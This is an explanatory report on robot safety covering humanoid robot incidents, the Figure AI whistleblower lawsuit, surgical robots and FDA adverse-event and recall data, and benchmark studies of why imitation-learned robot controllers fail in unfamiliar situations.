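On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing moves inspired by kung fu kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in a botanical garden in Urumqi, north-western China. The robot was a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. The organisers said that the boy had no serious injuries and didn't need to go to hospital. Kowal (2026) concludes in the Polish news article *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* that the robot was apparently running through a programmed sequence when the child came within its reach.

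If so, this accident has more in common with the 2018 death in the robot cell than with a misjudgement by an AI, because a machine repeated its movements while a person was in the way. The factory at least had a cell, whereas a performance draws people close, and small children can't be expected to know where a kick will land. The simplest safeguard would have been a barrier beyond the robot's reach. Kowal argues for requiring manufacturers to build in protection, which might also help, but they can't control where an event organiser lets the audience stand.

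A robot described as "programmed" may still use learned software. Humanoids often use a learned controller to keep their balance while they carry out movements that a person has chosen. Kowal says the G1 has advanced systems for balance and for recognising its surroundings, but doesn't explain how they work or whether the robot was using the recognition system during the show. Nothing in the article suggests that either system caused the kick.

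The G1 weighs more than 30 kilograms and has powerful joints, so the mild outcome was partly luck. Kowal also mentions a video from March 2026 in which a dancing humanoid hit a child in the face, again without serious injury. A legged robot can also hurt people by falling on them, but Kowal doesn't describe a loss of balance in either case.

In another close call, in September 2026, a Unitree robot being tested in China kicked at an engineer and nearly hit him in the face, according to the Greek news site iefimerida's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026). Organiser's *Humanoid robot’s attack-like moves spark safety concerns in China* (2026) seems to describe the same incident and adds that the robot appeared to knock the engineer's remote control away. A video of a kick can't show whether the cause was a wrong command, a software error or a learned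 controller behaving badly, so the evidence falls well short of supporting the headline's suggestion of an attack.

If the engineer meant to stop the robot with the remote control, he lost that safeguard when the robot kicked it out of his hand. Hand-held controls can also be triggered by accident. NIOSH describes a worker who wore the wired controller of a demolition robot at his waist. While moving the power cable, he bumped the controller against the machine, which then moved and pinned him against a wall. A person was in charge of that robot the whole time, and the accident did not depend on AI.

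### The Figure AI lawsuit

The most detailed allegations about humanoids come from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel claims that Figure fired him for warning its executives about dangers to employees and future customers.

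In one incident described in the complaint, a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the stainless-steel door. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* also reports Gruendel's claims about impact tests on the Figure 02 model. The measured impacts were supposedly twenty times the pain threshold, and Gruendel estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull.

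News accounts of the tests don't give the robot's speed, the part that struck or the surface it hit, all of which affect such measurements. If the numbers are roughly right, they matter whatever software the robot uses, because a bad decision by a strong, fast robot is more likely to hurt someone badly than the same decision by a weak, slow one.

According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post on the lawsuit, Gruendel also alleges that Figure dropped work on certifying its emergency stop, and that employees stood near the robots without the required barriers or training. He says the company removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, adds the claim that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. If so, other incidents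 like the one with the refrigerator may have gone unrecorded.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said it had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit the "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel's side cites a pay rise and a positive review a few weeks before the dismissal. But Gruendel had praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" in a public post in June 2025, though that post was mainly about the robot's battery. None of this settles whether the robots were dangerous, because the dismissal could have been fair or unfair whether or not they were safe.

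This case most plausibly involved a learned model, since Figure develops its own vision-language-action model, Helix. But the published accounts don't identify what was controlling the robot when it hit the refrigerator. It could have been Helix, a scripted test or a remote operator. The robot's logs might show which, if Figure kept them and the lawsuit brings them into evidence.

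## What has gone wrong in operating rooms and hospitals?

The best-known reports of AI harming surgical patients concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi isn't a robot, and nobody has established whether its AI contributed to the injuries. Most surgical robots leave every movement to the surgeon, and researchers are still using animals to test learned models that operate by themselves.

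### Who moves the instruments

Surgeons still control operations, according to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026). The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, which a surgeon moves from a console. Hospitals used it for about 3.15 million operations in 2025, according to a figure from its maker cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). If a da Vinci cuts the wrong blood vessel, either the surgeon steered it there or something broke, most likely.

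Some surgical robots do more on their own. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorts 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023 into five levels of autonomy. The descriptions of the top two levels here follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review that uses the same scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Example |
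|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for a new joint |
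| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 | None |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 | None |

An autonomy level means little unless the author names the scale. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4, while Lee, Baker and colleagues put it at level 3. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial systems at level 0 (no autonomy).

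A high level of autonomy doesn't imply a learned model either. TSolution One mills bone while the surgeon watches, yet neither its FDA documents nor its marketing mentions machine learning. Only two of the 49 robots had machine learning in their FDA submissions, for tasks such as matching the patient's body to a scan, moving the camera and measuring distances. The websites of three others advertised machine learning, but their FDA summaries didn't mention it. After an accident, an investigator who relied on the FDA summary could therefore miss a learned component, and one who relied on the website could look for a component that was mainly a marketing claim.

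### Learned models that operate on animals

In 2021, the STAR robot stitched together the intestines of live pigs. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, 2021) describes how the robot generated plans, the operator chose one, and the robot carried it out. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on STAR, compares that kind of surgery to a self-driving car on a carefully mapped route, because the team had to mark the tissue beforehand.

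Krieger's newer robot, SRT-H, doesn't need the marks. It moves the da Vinci's instruments using a model trained on recordings of surgeons at work. One part of the model predicts which stage the operation has reached, and another turns the camera image into a movement. In 2025 the team tested it on eight dead pigs, and it completed all eight procedures without human intervention.

In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Krieger said that the robot performed the second of three stages of gallbladder removal. It put three clips on an artery and three on the bile duct, then cut between them. News reports such as ZME Science's said more broadly that the robot removed the gallbladders. The robot was slower than the one surgeon the team compared it with, partly because the researchers wanted time to intervene.

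The robot could also correct some of its own mistakes. If the clipper missed the artery on the first try, the robot tried again, because the researchers had deliberately added badly aligned starts to the training recordings. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladder operations, also includes such recoveries. A missed clip is fairly easy to recover from, since the camera shows it and nothing irreversible has happened. But a model that mistook the main bile duct for the small duct leading out of the gallbladder might place all its clips neatly and then cut the wrong duct.

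SRT-H made a more worrying mistake during training, when it sometimes proposed cutting the left artery when it should have placed a clip, according to Courthouse News' *Robot at Johns Hopkins performs first autonomous surgery* (2025). The researchers corrected it, and it needed no instructions in the eight tests. But eight successes can't rule out a high failure rate, since a robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through eight without a failure. Dead pigs also don't bleed, so the tests couldn't show how the robot would cope with blood blocking the camera's view.

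Yee and colleagues have since tried a learned model on live animals. They recorded a surgeon removing the appendix from four rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments, trained a model on 849 of the recordings, and let it control two robot arms on four other rabbits. In three of these, the model went from the first grasp to the final cut, made with an electrically heated instrument, in 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

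The fourth operation failed at the handover, before the model did anything. The surgeon handed over control while the robot's left arm was in an awkward configuration. A conventional limit on joint movement, which needed no AI, stopped the robot and prevented anything worse. The surgeon then finished by hand.

A different learned component did fail. It used the video to predict which of four phases the operation had reached, the last being the cut. In earlier tests on a dead rabbit, it typically jumped to the cutting phase within about 10 seconds, because the images differed from those in its training, and the software only allowed the phase to advance. The researchers therefore had the surgeon choose the phase with a keypress in the live operations. During those operations, its predictions matched the surgeon's choices only 24.6% of the time.

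That keypress matters a good deal to the result. In simulation, the robot completed its full approach in 13 of 16 attempts when given the correct phase, but in only 4 of 16 when it relied on a predictor trained on the demonstration videos. The three successful operations had a surgeon and a model working together, so they don't show that the model could have managed without the surgeon.

The simulations also showed that developers who choose a model only by its average error can pick the most dangerous version. As the researchers retrained more of the network that interprets images, its average error on recorded demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 1 in 16 to 11 in 16.

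*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested a robot that held the thread while a surgeon both sewed up artificial tissue and supervised the robot. The robot got 23 of 25 stitches (92%) right, but the surgeon needed five good stitches in a row, and only three of the five rounds achieved that. In the other two, the gripper went so far off target on the last stitch that the surgeon had to let go of an instrument to correct it.

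Even a humanoid robot in the operating room may not make any of the decisions. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes gallbladder removals from two live pigs in which surgeons controlled the humanoids remotely. Both operations succeeded, but the team paused five times, for more than three minutes each time, to recalibrate or move the robot. UC San Diego, whose researchers ran the study, also lists the delay between the surgeon's movement and the robot's as an unsolved problem. These problems came from remote control, not from a learned model.

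### TruDi before and after machine learning

Ear, nose and throat surgeons use the TruDi system to see where their instruments are during sinus operations, which take place close to the brain and major arteries. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its distributor, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the system's software would now use machine learning.

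A Reuters investigation, published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined what happened next. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. According to these reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

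Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. Between them, the lawsuits allege that the system was arguably safer before AI was added, and that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Reuters couldn't verify the allegations. The same surgeon performed both operations and was a paid consultant to Acclarent. This makes the two cases weaker evidence of a general defect than two cases from unconnected hospitals would be, though it doesn't show that either the surgeon or the system was at fault.

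Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that someone was using TruDi in an operation where something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and the injuries. Integra has an interest in that conclusion. Integra is right that the reports don't establish a cause, but that isn't evidence that the system worked properly.

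Acclarent says that TruDi uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the doctor selects. This makes it harder to tell whether the AI contributed to the injuries, because the complaint in the reports is mostly a different one, that TruDi showed instruments in the wrong place. Mislabelled anatomy might mislead a surgeon in a similar way. But the same complaint could arise if a tracking sensor moved or the patient's head didn't line up properly with the scan, and both can happen in a navigation system without AI. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need to compare the instrument's position on the surgeon's screen with its real position and check which part of the software produced the error.

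### What adverse event reports can show

An adverse event report is a notice to a medical regulator about an injury or malfunction involving a device. The FDA keeps these reports in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must file them, while doctors and other health professionals can do so voluntarily, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

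The TruDi reports don't show whether the failure rate rose after the AI was added, because they don't give the number of operations. The number of reports rose from eight in about three years, or fewer than three a year, to 100 in about four years, or 25 a year. If surgeons had used TruDi in 1,000 operations a year before the change and 10,000 a year afterwards (both numbers are invented), the rate would have fallen slightly, from 2.7 to 2.5 reports per 1,000 operations. If the number of operations had stayed the same, the rate would have risen about ninefold.

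The number of reports can also change even if the device does not. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and a lawsuit or news story may prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored. Software failures can equally go unreported if the surgeon blames a difficult patient or their own technique.

It can be hard to tell from a report whether a device's algorithm caused a failure, so counting reports may overstate how often algorithms fail. There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data and some to "user confusion". However, Medtronic was judging its own product, and it declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

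Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, around 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Neither number is a count of AI failures, because a report about an AI-enabled device may concern a broken cable, and a report that mentions software may concern ordinary code. Some AI failures may also not be identified as such, because the person filing the report may not know that a learned model was involved.

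The FDA warns that the reports often lack detail and can't establish blame on their own. They are still useful for deciding what to investigate, and the increase in reports about TruDi is a good reason to investigate it.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

A recall is firmer evidence of a problem than a report, because somebody has decided that the device needs correcting or removing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of those recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route, according to the study.

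The study estimates that only about 3.4% of AI devices were recalled in their first year, so the 43% should not be read as the share of devices that ran into trouble in that time. The study also counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall, so one underlying problem could account for several of the 182.

Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delayed or lost functions, and only 14 to physical hazards. These categories don't show whether a learned model was responsible. The study also left out software updates that the manufacturer hadn't labelled as recalls, so it may have missed some corrections to the AI.

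Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. Testing on patients or patient data may catch problems before a product goes on sale, but companies that test more may also be more careful in other ways. A study like this can't separate the two explanations.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. Ren and colleagues have since made a separate count, using data up to August 2024, and found recalls for 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices (4.8%), which is lower than the study's 6.3% but of the same order. Recalls affected 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The most commonly reported problems with recalled devices involved how people used them, ahead of software faults.

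Few of these devices are robots. Radiology accounts for 78% of the AI-enabled devices on the US market, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, and much of that is software that reads scans. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of devices combining software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Robots belong to the first group. But machines also have motors, batteries and joints that can fail, so the gap doesn't show that AI is more dangerous inside a machine.

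### Delivery, rehabilitation and care robots

If a hospital delivery robot runs over a nurse's foot, the accident probably won't appear in any of these medical data. The robot carries linen or meals and doesn't treat anyone, so in the United States it isn't normally a medical device. The nurse's injury would belong in the workplace records, which rarely identify a robot's software. If the robot hits a visitor, the accident may not appear in either system, and the hospital's own incident file could be the only record.

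A powered exoskeleton used in rehabilitation to help a patient walk is a medical device, so a fall caused by a malfunction should lead to a report to the FDA. The recall studies don't show how often such falls happen. Ren and colleagues grouped physical medicine, the specialty that covers rehabilitation, with ten other specialties, including orthopaedics, dentistry and general surgery. Six of the 74 devices in that group had a recall, and the published table doesn't show whether any of the six was a rehabilitation robot.

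Whether a care robot counts as a medical device depends on its job. A machine that lifts patients out of bed usually would, while one that fetches a glass of water or reminds somebody to take their pills might not, even if both use the same learned model to recognise people. To find out how often that model fails, someone would have to search medical reports, workplace records and hospital files, and would need the product's name to connect them.

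## Why do learned robot controllers fail on situations they were not trained for?

Most learned robot controllers copy recordings of people doing a task well, so their training data contain very little about what to do after something goes wrong. A small slip can put the robot in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to slip again. In simulation, vision-language-action models (VLAs) that normally completed 79–97% of household tasks completed only about 40–63% when researchers blurred the camera image, delayed the robot's commands or disturbed it in some other way. Many of those failures would be harmless, but the usual scores don't distinguish them from the harmful ones.

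### Learning by imitation

To teach a robot to put a cup on a shelf, a person typically steers it through the task many times while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and each movement. Training then adjusts a model until its movements resemble the recorded ones. Engineers call the resulting controller a policy. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, training makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

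*‖π(o, ℓ) − a‖²*

Here *o* is what the robot's sensors record, *ℓ* is the instruction, *a* is the movement the person made and *π(o, ℓ)* is the movement the policy produces. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) traces imitation learning back to ALVINN, an early neural network that steered a vehicle.

The review also describes how averaging demonstrations can cause a collision. If half the demonstrators move the cup to the left of a bottle and half to the right, the movement with the smallest average error goes straight into the bottle. Many newer policies avoid this by generating one plausible movement instead of an average.

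The formula also measures errors only in situations the demonstrators reached, which is harder to fix. When a robot makes a wrong movement, it changes what its camera shows next, whereas a photo classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect the next picture. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that this feedback from actions to later inputs makes errors compound.

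### How small errors compound

Suppose a gripper closes slightly too far to the left and tilts the cup. None of the demonstrators tilted the cup, so the policy has no example to follow and may push it over.

Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step. Its chance of getting through 500 steps without one is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one slip. A robot that makes 20 movements a second takes 500 steps in 25 seconds.

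The number of wrong movements depends on whether the robot can recover from a mistake. If it always recovers immediately, it makes an average of 0.5 wrong movements in 500 steps and 1 in 1,000. If it never recovers, every movement after the first mistake is also wrong, and the average rises to about 107 in 500 steps and 368 in 1,000, so doubling the length of the task more than triples the number of wrong movements.

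Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic limit on this growth:

*J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε*

*J* is the expected total penalty for a task with *T* steps, each carrying a penalty of at most 1, and *ε* is how often the policy departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert reaches. The policy has at most a *Tε* chance of leaving the expert's path during the task, and leaving it adds at most *T* to the total penalty. The policy's *J* can therefore exceed the expert's by up to *T²ε*, which grows with the square of the task's length.

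The total error grows this fast on some tasks, but more slowly on those where the robot can undo its mistakes. For example, a robot can pick up a block it has misplaced, but it usually can't repair a glass it has dropped.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The partly trained policy controls the robot, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the researchers add these labels to the training data and train the policy again. After enough rounds, and under certain conditions, the expected cost grows only in proportion to *T*. They tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes hurt no one. It is harder to use near people, because the unfinished policy has to make real mistakes to learn from them.

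Developers can also deliberately record difficult situations, as the researchers behind the surgical robot SRT-H did by including badly aligned starts. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses this kind of exploratory data as a way to limit compounding errors.

The classic limit counts how often the robot's action differs from the expert's and assumes that a mistake adds at most 1 to the total error per step. But robots choose from a continuous range of movements, where even a close imitation is slightly off, and the worst case is much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the task's length, even in settings that look harmless. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) presents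 an analysis in which the error can double with every step.

Action chunking reduces this growth. The policy produces several movements at once, and the robot carries them all out before the policy uses a new image. With chunks of ten, the worst-case growth factor per step falls from 2 to about 1.27, according to the formula in that analysis. But ten movements at 20 a second take half a second, and during that time the policy can't respond to a hand that has just entered the camera's view.

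These are worst cases, and researchers disagree about how much they matter in practice. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether behaviour cloning necessarily gets so much worse on long tasks, and report experiments in which its shortfall did not grow with task length. *ContextFlow* (2026) measured how far two policies strayed from an expert's path in 50 test runs of a pick-and-place task. The policies were about equally accurate for the first 30 steps, then one drifted noticeably further than the other. Unfamiliar arrangements of the task made the drift worse. So errors do compound in practice, but how much depends a good deal on the policy and the task.

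### Disturbing one thing at a time

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores of 94.4% to 98.9%.

A 2025 benchmark called LIBERO-Plus, whose approach later tests built on, showed that those scores can fall sharply when the tasks are altered. It has 10,030 versions of the LIBERO tasks, with changes to the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of objects. According to the leaderboard that Yang and colleagues reproduce, the model OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% on these versions, compared with 97.1% on the original tasks. The older OpenVLA scored 15.6% overall and 0.8% when the camera had moved.

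In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also disturbed the robot's sense of its own position and the commands sent to its arm. They tested seven VLAs on 40 tasks, applying 22 disturbances one at a time at three strengths. With five runs per combination, each model completed 13,200 disturbed runs, plus 200 normal ones. The best model, π0.5, fell from 97.0% to 62.7%, and the weakest, UniVLA, from 79.0% to 39.7%.

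The table shows what share of their normal success rate the models kept under five of the more damaging disturbances. A model whose success rate fell from 90% to 45% would have kept 50%.

| Disturbance | Average success kept | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the camera image blocked | 32.7% | 22.8–44.2% |
| Wrong readings of the gripper's position | 39.1% | 29.3–50.7% |
| Motion blur | 45.9% | 2.3–68.6% |
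| Commands carried out late | 47.7% | 42.3–58.8% |
| Irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 48.5% | 0.4–71.7% |

The models varied widely, which matters to anyone choosing a robot. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA almost to zero, while the other five models kept around 60–73% of their success. The normal scores did not reveal this difference, since AVA-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 both scored 95%. Late commands did more damage than missing ones in every model, perhaps because a late command responds to a scene that has already changed.

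The overall figures of 40–63% don't predict how often a robot would fail in a particular workplace. They give every disturbance equal weight, but a warehouse may often have bad lighting and rarely have delayed commands. Chen and colleagues also stopped every run after 220 steps, so a robot that was only slowed down could count as having failed.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret et al., 2026) found a much smaller effect. Its disturbances lowered the success rates of three VLAs by only 2 percentage points on average. Rewording the instruction lowered scores by 6–8 points, while changing the image raised them slightly. Li and colleagues attribute this increase partly to chance.

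The two results are less contradictory than they look. RoboPRO has only one blur setting, nominally as strong as the mildest of LIBERO-MOR's three defocus levels, and it doesn't include delayed commands or false position readings. Li and colleagues also trained the models on varied scenes and on 20 wordings of each instruction. How robust a policy seems depends heavily on how strong the disturbances are and how closely they resemble its training conditions.

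### Several disturbances at once

Testing disturbances one at a time can miss edge cases like the dark coat against the dark pallet. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested six policies on 400 setups at each of three disturbance strengths. They changed the camera, lighting, starting position, image quality, arm movement and wording separately, then all six together.

The policy VLA-JEPA failed 13% of the tests that combined changes at the mildest strength. Three-quarters of these failures were in setups where it had coped with each change separately. An engineer who tested only one change at a time would have marked those setups as safe.

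Other setups failed under at least one separate change but succeeded under the combination. For OpenVLA-OFT at medium strength, 13.5% of setups failed only in combination and 13.75% improved this way, so the average hardly moved even though more than a quarter of the outcomes changed. The largest share of changed outcomes was 34.5%, for VLA-JEPA at medium strength.

Part of that 34.5% may be due to chance, because VLA-JEPA's movements have a random element and some outcomes would change if researchers ran the same test again. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests and got similar rates, but chance would also produce similar rates each time. The result for OpenVLA-OFT is stronger evidence because OpenVLA-OFT isn't one of the three policies they identify as random.

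### When the robot's own body changes

A worn joint can also put a controller in a situation it was not trained for. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked each of a simulated arm's seven joints in turn. The success rate of the model π0.5 fell from 96.6% to an average of 48.4%. It was still 86.9% with one joint locked but fell to zero with another, largely because locking that joint made many of the tasks physically impossible.

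The tasks are still possible with extra friction, but average success fell to 55.1% at the highest setting. The policy's commands may be reasonable, but the arm doesn't move as it did in training, and the gap between the commanded and actual movement grows.

Jo and colleagues then ran the robot with a locked joint for different lengths of time before releasing the joint. The longer it had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task, even though the arm was working normally again. By then the arm had drifted too far from the positions in the training data. A hardware fault can therefore trigger a functional insufficiency, and the robot may still fail the task even if the fault is repaired partway through.

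### Doing the trained task instead

A policy can also move competently but do the wrong thing. When Yang and colleagues gave their model a new goal in familiar scenes, it completed 20.4% of the tasks. The other models they compared completed between 0% and 6.8%.

In both recorded failures on the instruction "turn off the stove", the robot turned the burner on, which was the task it had learned. In two of six recorded failures on an instruction to put a wine bottle on the stove, it carried the bottle to the rack, where the bottle had gone in training. These cases show that a robot sometimes does a task it has learned instead of the one it was given, but there are too few of them to show how often.

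Some policies may fail because they recognise the scene and make little use of the instruction. OpenVLA succeeded 97.3% of the time when researchers reworded the instruction and never when they changed the goal, as we would expect from a policy that didn't use the instruction. Sawada and Kasahara also tested MINERVA, a tiny policy that receives a task number instead of a sentence. It scored 93.9% on the normal LIBERO tasks, so a policy can score highly on them without understanding language.

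Yang and colleagues also gave their model instructions about objects that weren't in the scene. It moved things anyway, grasping an unrelated plate in one run and knocking over a bottle in another. They attribute this to the demonstrations, which all end in success, so the policy never learns that the right response is sometimes to do nothing.

They addressed this by adding 240 training examples in which the instruction didn't match the scene and the correct action was to stay still. The robot then moved in about 41% of the video frames recorded with mismatched instructions. After they also trained the model on written descriptions of what was in each scene, the robot no longer moved in these tests and still completed all 20 tests with feasible instructions.

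A separate check meant to block impossible instructions failed at first. All its examples of impossible instructions came from the same group of scenes, so it learned to recognise those scenes and blocked every task in them, including feasible tasks. A learned safeguard can therefore have the same weakness as the policy it supervises.

### Task failure and dangerous failure

Under an ordinary benchmark, a robot succeeds if it delivers the cup, even if it sweeps a knife off the table on the way, and fails if it stops short of the cup without hurting anyone.

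Li and colleagues designed RoboPRO to detect this. They count a contact as hazardous if the robot moves an object it wasn't supposed to touch by more than 1 centimetre, turns it by more than about 6 degrees, or presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons. The cluttered scenes have 6 to 15 extra objects in the way of the robot's arms. The table gives the results for π0.5, calculated from their rounded rates.

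| Outcome | Clear scenes | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no hazardous contact | 66% | 48% |
| Task completed, hazardous contact | 4% | 13% |
| Task failed, hazardous contact | 8% | 19% |
| Task failed, no hazardous contact | 22% | 20% |

Clutter lowered the ordinary success rate only from 70% to 61%, but raised the rate of hazardous contact from 12% to 32%. Harmless failures were about as common as before. Most of the harm appeared with just six extra objects.

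Longer tasks were also more dangerous. When a task combined two to four skills instead of one, the share of runs in which the robot made a hazardous contact and failed the task rose from 10% to 23%. The share in which it made a hazardous contact but completed the task stayed at 9%. Li and colleagues think that errors compound until the robot reaches situations unlike those in its training data, where it fails both to complete the task and to avoid obstacles.

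Contact is an incomplete measure of danger. A robot that turns a stove on when asked to turn it off might not bump into anything.

### From a simulated table to a workplace

These simulated scenes contain no people, so the tests can't show how often a policy would hit somebody or how badly it would hurt them. The tests also run the policy without the safeguards a robot at work may have, such as a scanner that triggers a protective stop, a limit on its force or software that detects approaching failure. Any of these could turn a dangerous failure into a delay. On the other hand, a workplace contains situations that no benchmark designer thought of.

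The results apply less directly to a warehouse robot that uses a learned model only to recognise objects. Its conventional planner calculates each route from the robot's measured position, so being slightly off course doesn't put the planner outside any training data. The recogniser can still mistake a person for a pallet, but the robot is less likely to drift the way an imitation policy does.

Tests of this size can't detect rare failures either. Even if a model succeeded in all 200 of LIBERO-MOR's normal runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a robot that handled 2,000 parcels a day would fail 30 times a day.

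Yang and colleagues tested their model on real robots, running seven tasks on four machines with 50 trials each. It succeeded in 70% of trials at packing a box and 100% at two sorting and pick-and-place tasks. This shows that the model works outside simulation, but they used the same camera layout as in training and didn't disturb the robots as the benchmarks do.

Jo and colleagues tested how a learned policy handled a locked joint on a real robot arm. The policy moved a bowl in every trial when the arm worked normally and failed in every trial when they locked either of two joints. With an added model that corrected the arm's movements, it succeeded in most trials. They tested only one task on one arm, and they left out the other joints partly because locking them could have damaged the robot.

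The model that predicted the stage of surgery in the rabbit experiments also failed on unfamiliar images, but investigators haven't traced any of the workplace accidents described earlier to a learned policy.

### Would more data and larger models close the gap?

If robots fail because a situation is unfamiliar, the obvious remedy is to train them on more situations, and companies are trying this on a large scale. *Compounding Physical RSI* (2026) cites Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Xiaomi's robotics team that was trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot movements.

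Some evidence supports this approach. In RoboPRO's cluttered scenes, π0.5 completed more tasks than its predecessor π0 and had hazardous contacts in fewer runs (32% against 45%). On LIBERO-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on disturbed examples scored 79.6%, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary version. When the camera was moved, the score rose from 56.4% to 92.8%.

But that version was trained on the same kinds of disturbance that it was tested on, and it did no better when the robot's starting position changed (30.3% against 31.9%). This is good evidence that engineers can fix a weakness they know about, but it is not much evidence about weaknesses they haven't noticed.

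The choice of data may matter more than the amount. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on 8,000 demonstrations, half in clear scenes and half in cluttered ones, and it succeeded in 64.1% of tests. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised this only to 65.0%. By contrast, a model trained on 8,000 demonstrations in clear scenes succeeded in 23.8% of cluttered tests, compared with 55.4% for one trained only in clutter. Li and colleagues started with a model already trained on much larger datasets, so their results don't rule out gains from enlarging those datasets.

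Making a controller larger does little on its own to prevent these failures. UniVLA has about 14,000 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as MINERVA, yet Sawada and Kasahara found that both scored 93.9% under normal conditions. UniVLA's success rate fell to 3.8% under the strongest camera changes.

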